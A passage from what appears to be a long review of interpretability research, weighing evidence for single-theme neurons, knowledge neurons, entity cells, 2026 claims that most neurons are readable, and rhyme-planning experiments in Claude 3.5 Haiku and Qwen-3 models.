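Here μ is the average activation on texts with that label and σ is the standard deviation. If business texts average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the business range runs from 3 to 5. An activation of 7 in the same neuron would not count as business.

Extreme activations can mislead. One neuron, for example, was mainly associated with business news. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about earnings and share prices, but those near the upper end also included databases and microchips.

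Haider and colleagues tested the idea causally by setting activations to zero only when they fell within a label's range, and comparing this with zeroing the same neurons entirely. In GPT-2, on encyclopedia topics, zeroing whole neurons cut accuracy on the target topic by 81 percentage points and on other topics by 15. Zeroing only the range cut them by 78 and 1.5 points. Zeroing only the range was less selective in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model that the team hadn't fine-tuned for the task. On news categories, both methods cut accuracy on the target category by 93 points, but zeroing only the range still cut accuracy on the other categories by 48 points, compared with 66 for whole neurons.

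These interventions changed 30% to 50% of a layer's neurons at once, where "neuron" again means a coordinate of the layer's output vector. They therefore support a claim about ranges across many neurons together, but don't show that one neuron stands for business within one range. The ranges also separate only the labels in the dataset, so a researcher who writes "between 3 and 5, this neuron means business" still has to check what else in ordinary text gives the neuron a value between 3 and 5.

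### The sentiment neuron: sufficient for some things, unnecessary for others

Modern work on language model neurons that stand for one theme largely begins with *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state through the text, to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one byte at a time. The state had 4,096 units, one of which tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096.

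The unit also affected what the network wrote. Fixing it at a positive value produced mostly positive reviews, and fixing it at a negative value produced negative reviews that sometimes contained positive sentences. This is good evidence that changing the unit is sufficient to change the sentiment of the text, at least for product reviews.

Radford and colleagues suggested that almost all the sentiment information in the network sat in this one unit. The comparison of 92.30% and 92.88% doesn't establish that, because other units could contain the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by training classifiers without the unit. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the same kind of film reviews and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on another dataset. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on the second dataset, each using 100 randomly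 chosen units. Most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

A classifier could therefore read sentiment from the network without the sentiment neuron. The network may still have needed that neuron to write with sentiment, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input and left the network intact. To test that, they would have had to ablate the neuron while the network generated reviews.

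*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later paper, reports that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment across several models and tasks, and that intervening on this direction affects the output. A direction can involve many neurons, so this finding supports the idea of a simple sentiment variable but not the claim that it belongs to one neuron.

### Knowledge neurons and their critics

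Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a more ambitious claim, that a handful of neurons in BERT express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They scored each MLP neuron by raising its activation from zero to its usual value, w̄, and adding up the resulting changes in the probability P of the right answer:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0)

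The second equality follows from ordinary calculus and means that the score, as defined, equals the drop in the answer's probability when that one neuron is set to zero. For each fact, the team kept neurons that scored highly across many paraphrases, such as "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital is". They adjusted the cut-off for each type of fact until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the finding of about four neurons per fact partly reflects that choice.

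Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for being active had almost no effect. Because the team had selected the fact's neurons for their effect on the answer, some drop was almost guaranteed, so these results are weaker evidence of necessity and sufficiency than they appear. The evidence from fresh text is more informative. On web sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, with Dublin masked, neurons of this kind had an average activation of 0.485. On sentences chosen only for mentioning Ireland, with a random word masked, the average was 0.019.

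A 29% drop in probability also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. If "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.43 and the next candidate has 0.10, the model still answers "Dublin". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this a central criticism in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the same method to grammar and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, as expected, but it changed the model's choice between the grammatical and the ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases.

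The plural neuron also affected the word "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but can precede singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that calling these patterns "knowledge" is misleading. The small effect on answers and the sensitivity to word frequency are more serious problems for the claim than the method's success on grammar. That success does not by itself refute the claim, because a model could use the same kind of neuron for both grammar and knowledge.

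*Necessity* can also fail because neurons are redundant. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of "degenerate" knowledge neurons in a trained network, where suppressing either neuron alone does little but suppressing both sharply lowers the probability of the answer. The two-node refusal example has the same redundancy. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a model with BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons has about 680 million pairs. The paper tests only pairs of candidate neurons that it has already located.

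*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a small replication that contradicts the original account more directly. Eight neurons ranked among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 prompts about different facts. If neurons stored individual facts, such as Paris or Jupiter, the top-scoring ones should differ from fact to fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper argues that these neurons route information, and that a high score reflects influence on the answer rather than storage of the fact. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no overlap between facts of different types. Twenty prompts are too few to settle the disagreement, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) still lists the interpretation of knowledge neurons as an open question.

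### A stronger recent case: entity cells

The best recent evidence for something like a motif neuron comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. The team looked for neurons tied to 200 well-known people, places and other entities in Qwen2.5-7B. For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked neurons by

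S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the activation relative to its level on general prompts. The score favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the entity. It doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to other entities, so high precision doesn't follow from a high score.

To test whether each candidate neuron affected recall, the team multiplied its activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the measure of the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 showed a similarly selective effect. To test whether a neuron was sufficient for recall, the team replaced the entity's name with "X", set the activations there to an average over entities, and then activated that entity's neuron. A right answer appeared among the model's top five next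 tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when the team used the average alone or activated the wrong entity's neuron. The search also found the same neuron for most misspellings of a name, and for several acronyms and foreign-language forms.

The wrong-cell control makes this much more convincing than a gallery, because it rules out that any strong push would produce the answer. "Necessity" still overstates the first result, since flipping an activation's sign pushes the network in the opposite direction, which can do damage that removing the neuron would not. The sufficiency test covered 109 questions that the model already answered correctly with the name present, about entities whose cells had passed the first test. The team also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which they acknowledge could make the result look better. The causal evidence was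 weaker in the six other models.

Yona and colleagues say single-neuron effects are common but not universal, and may not be the only mechanism. A fair summary is that, in one model, activating a single neuron often restores access to facts about a well-known entity.

How much a model depends on a single neuron also varies with the model's size. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a neuron that was active on French text in a model with 70 million parameters, and the prediction error on French rose by 8%. Zeroing the same kind of neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the error by 0.2%. The larger model depended on its neuron far less, even though "active mainly on French" might describe both neurons.

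### A case where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the themes that a language model ought to contain. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, avoided this problem by making their own data. They generated 25,000 random DNA sequences and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from 12 short patterns that proteins are known to bind. The network's task was to identify which of the 12 motifs each sequence contained.

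The network was convolutional, so its first layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the sequence. Max-pooling then divides the sequence into windows and keeps only each filter's strongest response in each window. A wide window discards most of the information about where that response occurred.

The width of the window largely determined whether one filter represented a whole motif. Only 0.7% of the first-layer filters matched a planted motif when windows were 2 positions wide, compared with 98% when they were 25 positions wide. The two networks were almost equally good at the task, scoring 0.966 and 0.973 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

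If one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG, a later layer can recognise the motif CACGTG as long as its input preserves the fact that the two halves are side by side. Narrow pooling windows preserve this, so training can leave the halves in separate filters. With wide windows the position is lost, and the network can do well only if a single filter detects all six letters. In a network with no pooling after the first layer, fewer than 1% of first-layer filters matched a planted motif, but about 85% of second-layer filters did.

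Good performance on a theme is therefore no evidence that a single unit represents it. The study also shows how a plausible label can be wrong. With windows of 4, 45% of the filters matched some motif in a standard database, but only 13% matched one that was actually in the data. Someone who didn't know which motifs were in the data could have reported the other matches as discoveries. Even in the tidy networks, each motif didn't have its own single filter. Nearly all of the 30 filters matched one of 12 motifs, so several filters represented versions of the same one. Koo and Eddy warn that the number of filters devoted to a motif doesn't reliably indicate its importance.

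The pattern was similar on real DNA, where narrow windows gave slightly better predictions but far fewer recognisable filters. The networks are small, and matching a filter to a motif doesn't test what happens when someone removes the filter. But a researcher can do the same kind of exercise with language models by training a small one on text with planted themes and checking whether the search for motif neurons finds those themes.

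### A checklist for "the neuron for X"

1. Write down what counts as X, and the threshold for firing, before looking at the neuron's top examples.
2. Measure recall on varied examples of X, including indirect ones that avoid the obvious words.
3. Measure precision on text in its natural proportions. Report how common X is, and include near misses.
4. Read passages from the whole range of activations in several datasets, and compare the gallery with one for a random direction.
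5. If the neuron came out of a search through thousands, repeat the tests on text that played no part in the search, since some will fit by chance.
6. Ablate the neuron. Report how often the output changes as well as how far a probability moves, and measure the effect on other themes.
7. Drive the neuron within the range of activations that occurs naturally, and compare it with driving a different neuron equally hard.
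8. Look for other neurons that do the same work, alone and together with this one.

Most neurons will pass only some of these tests. For each result, the table gives a sentence that the result can support, with invented figures for the sea neuron.

| Result | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| High recall, low precision | "This neuron fires on 90% of our sea passages, but only 8% of its firings are on the sea." |
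| High precision, low recall | "When this neuron fires, the passage is usually about the sea. It misses most sea passages." |
| High recall and precision, no intervention | "This neuron's activity identifies sea passages well in the three datasets we tested." |
| Precision only within a range | "Activations between 3 and 5 usually occur on sea passages. Higher ones do not." |
| Ablation weakens X | "Ablating this neuron reduced mentions of the sea by 30% on these prompts." |
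| Ablation does nothing, but driving produces X | "Raising this neuron's activation makes the model mention the sea. We found no sign that the model needs it to do so." |
| Ablation matters only for a pair | "Ablating either neuron had little effect. Ablating both reduced mentions of the sea by half." |
| Passes everything except uniqueness | "This is one of at least four neurons that affect whether the model writes about the sea." |
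| Passes all five tests | "In this model and on these inputs, we found no other neuron or group that does the work of this one for the sea." |

Even the last sentence is a weaker claim than "the neuron for the sea", because nobody can test every group of neurons or every kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with their French neuron, which also fired on French names in English text. They thought it probably had a single role, but said proving this would mean deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions.

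## What the 2026 findings on readable neurons support

As late as August 2026, the usual view was that neurons devoted to a single motif, such as the sea, are rare. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) started from the premise that neurons are polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context. In October and November, the interpretability company Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic argued that most neurons in current language models are readable, meaning that a short description covers most of what each one does. If they are right, a motif claim is initially more likely to hold than the older studies suggested, though mainly on the tests of recall and precision.

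### One main job for 90% of neuron poles

The dispute began with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped make the original case for polysemanticity. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" mainly do one thing, though many also have related minor jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

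A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the incoming vector and multiplies them. One number, the gate, largely controls whether the neuron fires, and the other sets the sign. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. A neuron that is positive on storms and negative on tax forms could therefore count as two poles with one job each. The 90% figure applies to poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and many of those would still have two jobs, one per pole. Anyone who names a motif neuron should say which sign the name applies to.

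Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and explains in a note that the percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds. Weak activations affect it most. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. The percentage also depends on the auditing tool. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool did not detect this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata did not consider having a single score very important, but included one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

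The audit makes it reasonable to expect a short description to fit the strong activations of most neurons in a model like this one. A claim about a particular theme needs more evidence. The *Titanic* neuron has one main job by Cammarata's standard, yet it could fail a strict precision test for the *Titanic*. It would be fair to report that its strongest activations are on the *Titanic* and its weaker ones extend to other ships and the technology of the period.

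These limits are easily lost in coverage of the essay. The headline of 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, translates in part as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible." The essay's figure of 99–100% is for the last layer of a redesigned image model.

Other researchers divide neurons more finely. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, hold that most neurons mix several concepts, and they developed a way to split a neuron's weights. An algorithm rotates the weight vector, keeping it close to the original, until the result strongly affects only a few tokens. It then masks those tokens and searches again, for 50 rounds. The results are "vocabulary channels". To remove a channel v, scaled to length 1, from the neuron's weights w, they compute

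w_ablated = w − (w · v)v

The neuron's activation fell towards zero on passages that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on passages that matched its other channels. This is good evidence that a neuron has parts that researchers can switch off separately. It doesn't show how many jobs the neuron has, because the number of channels depends partly on the number of rounds. The channels of one neuron might be "ship", "iceberg" and "captain", which Cammarata would probably count as one job. The two studies also used different models, so their results can't show which way of counting is better.

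### Were the classic examples misread?

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied it partly through synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts to maximize the neuron's activation. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks this method misled them. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images whether or not the neuron responded to them.

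Cammarata's team constrained the synthetic images to activate the network more as real images do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats all activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. On this reading, the neuron detects V shapes. The flames and water jets are the most persuasive evidence, because we wouldn't expect a cat or car detector to respond to them.

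The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had interpreted this as superposition, with the car signal stored among the dog neurons and recovered by later neurons. After tracing and ablating the connections, Cammarata's team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the supposed car signal, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

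Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each developing from an earlier one. One language model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This process would explain why the phrases share a neuron, but they still have no common theme, so a motif claim about the neuron would fail even if Cammarata's account is right.

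The idea also needs a limit, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. 高 gives the example of a neuron whose responses spread from yellow rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If every such chain counts as generalisation, no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture. Researchers could test the idea by using an early version of a model to predict what a neuron will respond to next, then checking a version from later in training.

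Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. 高 reports that the team cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable but broader, whereas superposition would predict neurons that mix unrelated things. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This is evidence against superposition in that layer, but curves and circles appear in many images. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared when features were rarely active, so a layer that detects common shapes is not the most likely place to find it. Names and obscure facts in a language model would be a harder test. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,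 web requests and Korean text, and the vision work does not explain this neuron.

Both sides may be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Even if this is right, several neurons could still carry the same theme.

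### What Goodfire's companion paper tested

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that accompany the essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in this model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested sparsity. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. With only 7.8% of these neurons left, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. The selection changes from token to token, so the other 92.2% are not a fixed set of useless neurons that one could delete.

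This makes strong activations the sensible place to start when studying a motif neuron. Weak ones may still matter for a rare theme, because the loss is an average over all text. If one token in a thousand is about the sea and the loss on those tokens doubles, the average rises by only about 0.1%. Before ignoring a sea neuron's weak activations, a researcher should measure how much removing them raises the loss on sea passages alone.

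The team then studied what each neuron does within circuits by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "tornado". A single mode supports the claim that a neuron plays one main role when it matters to the output, though other neurons may play the same role.

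The analysis of modes includes random-direction baselines. They are an important control because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. If random mixtures of neurons gave equally tidy modes, the tidiness would be little evidence about neurons in particular. The gap between neurons and random directions is therefore the number that matters.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

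- *Detection.* A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The team ablated a neuron and then put back activations predicted from its description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- *Writing.* Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

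These results are much stronger than those for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. But random text makes detection fairly easy, since even a description as broad as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. Rare firing also lowers precision, as it did for the sea neuron. If the judge is right 95% of the time, both on passages that activate a neuron and on passages that don't, and the neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out in ordinary text will activate the neuron.

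The simulation result is more useful for a motif claim because it ties the description to the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. It supports a claim such as "this description accounts for most of what the neuron contributes when it fires strongly". But all three tests start from the neuron and don't measure how much of the model's handling of Colorado depends on that neuron.

### A smaller share but a larger number

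The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about twenty times as many. The other three families of dense models (those without separate experts) showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

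| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons once this shared expert is included. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

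The router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends mostly place names to one expert, the neurons there will look selective partly because they rarely receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens as when the router did. The study does not yet include this check for Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

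These findings are compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have one clear job. But the findings count against inferring from a small percentage that only a few neurons are in use. When the largest Gemma model reads a sentence about the sea, most of those neurons may be processing grammar or other matters, but more than one could easily carry information about the sea.

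### Whether the texts were hard enough

In another reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on ordinary documents may not help. The post proposes testing descriptions on random words, system prompts, jailbreaks, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

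The post reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to think that Goodfire's descriptions would fail these tests. Its argument is still a good reason to name the texts that any motif claim is based on. The claim "this neuron fires on deception" might be based on novels and news reports, and a safety team would need to know that before using the neuron to monitor an AI agent.

### What a neuron adds to the output

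A neuron can look polysemantic to someone who reads only the passages that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. The standard automated description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

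Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports describing a neuron by what it contributes, and makes it more likely than older work suggested that the contribution is clear. It doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to one theme. The John neuron can be described as adding a name, but calling it "the Gospel neuron" would be wrong.

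The 1% figure also depends on what counts as unrelated. Avrahamy and colleagues found several channels in a neuron's output weights, all of which contribute whenever the neuron fires. The two results are compatible if most of a neuron's channels are related.

### Readable neurons that share the work

Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows most clearly that a neuron can have a clear meaning without being the only one that represents its theme. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, so the fact was spread out. It was still readable, because those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

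Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far less efficient, partly because they used the output of the whole MLP block instead of the activations of its hidden units. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is good evidence that neurons are a practical unit for describing a circuit, but it doesn't show that each theme has its own neuron, since a single rule of grammar took about 200.

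The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing method returned 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

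The neurons in a group vary more than its label suggests. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Both may well help produce the answer, but being in the group doesn't make either one a neuron for Dallas or Austin.

The strongest single result is that changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. This is much stronger evidence than a set of the neuron's top examples, because it shows a consistent effect on the output. However, the group contains three other neurons, and the experiment did not show that the model relies on this one alone. The result supports saying that changing this neuron often stops the model from naming the capital, but not that this is "the neuron for capitals".

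In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have done better because useful information lay outside the chosen neurons, or because they learned the benchmark's exact definition of harm from the labels. Either way, a readable neuron can be a useful detector without capturing everything the model represents about harm.

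The neurons were more competitive at steering, where adding their output vectors changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This supports the claim that the neurons are sufficient to change behaviour at the strengths tested, but such results are easy to overinterpret. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons is pushed, one at a time, in each direction. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron was pushed up.

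The pushes were between half and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual-stream vector at that layer. The catalogue covers a single prompt, and another language model labelled the replies without human checks. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the only difference was which prompts were processed in the same batch, though 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun. The smallpox reply shows that a large push along one neuron's output vector can produce that persona on that prompt. A researcher would still have to test whether the neuron fires on text about smallpox before calling it a smallpox neuron.

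## What it takes to show that a language model plans

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could do this by improvising, waiting until the line is nearly over to look for a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could also choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that leads to it.

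Anthropic's researchers write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

### The carrot and the rabbit

The team traced "rabbit" backwards with an attribution graph, a diagram of which transcoder features raised the activation of which others on one prompt. An important group of the features that led to "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had improvised, those features should have become active near the end of the line instead. At the line break, features for the closing sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed into others at the end of the second line that raise the score of the token "rabbit".

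The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Claude, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the team changed Claude's activations at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, Claude wrote a line ending in "green" that made sense but no longer rhymed.

The researchers also tried the swap at each position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The swap changed the last word only when they made it at the line break. They ran this test on one poem.

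A plan for the last word of a line should also affect the words before it, so the team drew a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote different words in the middle of the line, which led up to "habit" instead.

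Finally, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This is a large effect, since a couplet about the moon would hardly ever end in "rabbit" otherwise. But the score counts only the last word, and the published lines vary in how well the earlier words fit it. In one, pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", and both verbs suit the animal. In another, a bot "tried to be helpful and green", and nothing before "green" suits the colour.

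The 70% is the rate at which Claude followed an ending that the researchers had inserted, so it also doesn't measure how often Claude plans. The researchers found features for a word that Claude had planned itself in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half or Claude doesn't always plan, and the researchers could not tell which.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge such limits. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not preregister their hypotheses. Their surprise makes it less likely that they saw what they had hoped to see, but it doesn't correct for selection, because a surprising example is also more likely to get into a paper. Jim Maar, who later tested planned rhymes on open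 models, complained on the funding site Manifund that Anthropic had offered one piece of evidence from one prompt. He has a fair point about the test of position, but he overlooks the 25 poems.

### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

Researchers often look for planning by training a probe to read later words from a model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a successful probe does not show that the model plans. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict from its activations at 4 that it will write 10 three steps later. The probe can do this because it has learned that 10 eventually follows 4, even though the model only adds two to the last number and needs no representation of 10.

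Their experiment on animals in stories shows the same thing in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals the model would introduce. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly all layers.

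Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations contained a plan for the animal, the new animal should have appeared in the story. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the original animal remained. Part of a plan could have been stored at earlier positions, which the patch did not change. But the stories contained little preparation for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

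Other probing results need the same caution. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that activations in a small Llama model contain information about the coming paragraph, comparable to looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested predictions up to eight tokens ahead in models' written reasoning and found that accuracy generally fell with distance, except on tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out parity. Those tasks are also the most similar to counting in twos. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) usefully calls what probes find "planning-compatible" representations and reserves "causally active planning sites" for places where patching changes the output.

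### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, meaning planning the model does not write out, by two conditions. Suppose the model has read n tokens and has a representation of a word or concept t.

1. *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k > 1. The word must therefore come later than the very next token.
2. *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to produce words in between that make t fit.

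They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would meet the first condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not influenced the word in between, and the second condition is not met.

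Even when both conditions are met, a researcher can mislabel the representation. In the counting model, a researcher might label a direction "10 is coming in three steps" when it means "the current number is 4". Pushing the model along that direction would produce 6, 8 and 10, so both the later number and the numbers leading up to it would change, as they would if the model were planning. The researcher could catch the error by checking where else the direction is active, since it would respond to 4 and not to 10. The features in the next experiment do better on this check because they appear to represent the planned word in any context.

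### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main task used prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take account of a noun it has not yet written.

Of the 458 prompts, 353 called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models were right on more than 80% of the "a" prompts. On the "an" prompts, only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80%, and the two smallest models always wrote "a".

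Using transcoders, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features that favour writing "an". To test the role of such features, they selected planning features by a fixed rule. Each had to be active on the word "is" and either raise the score of the planned noun or have that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

- *Ablation.* On prompts that a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero lowered the probability of the right article, but only where it was "an".
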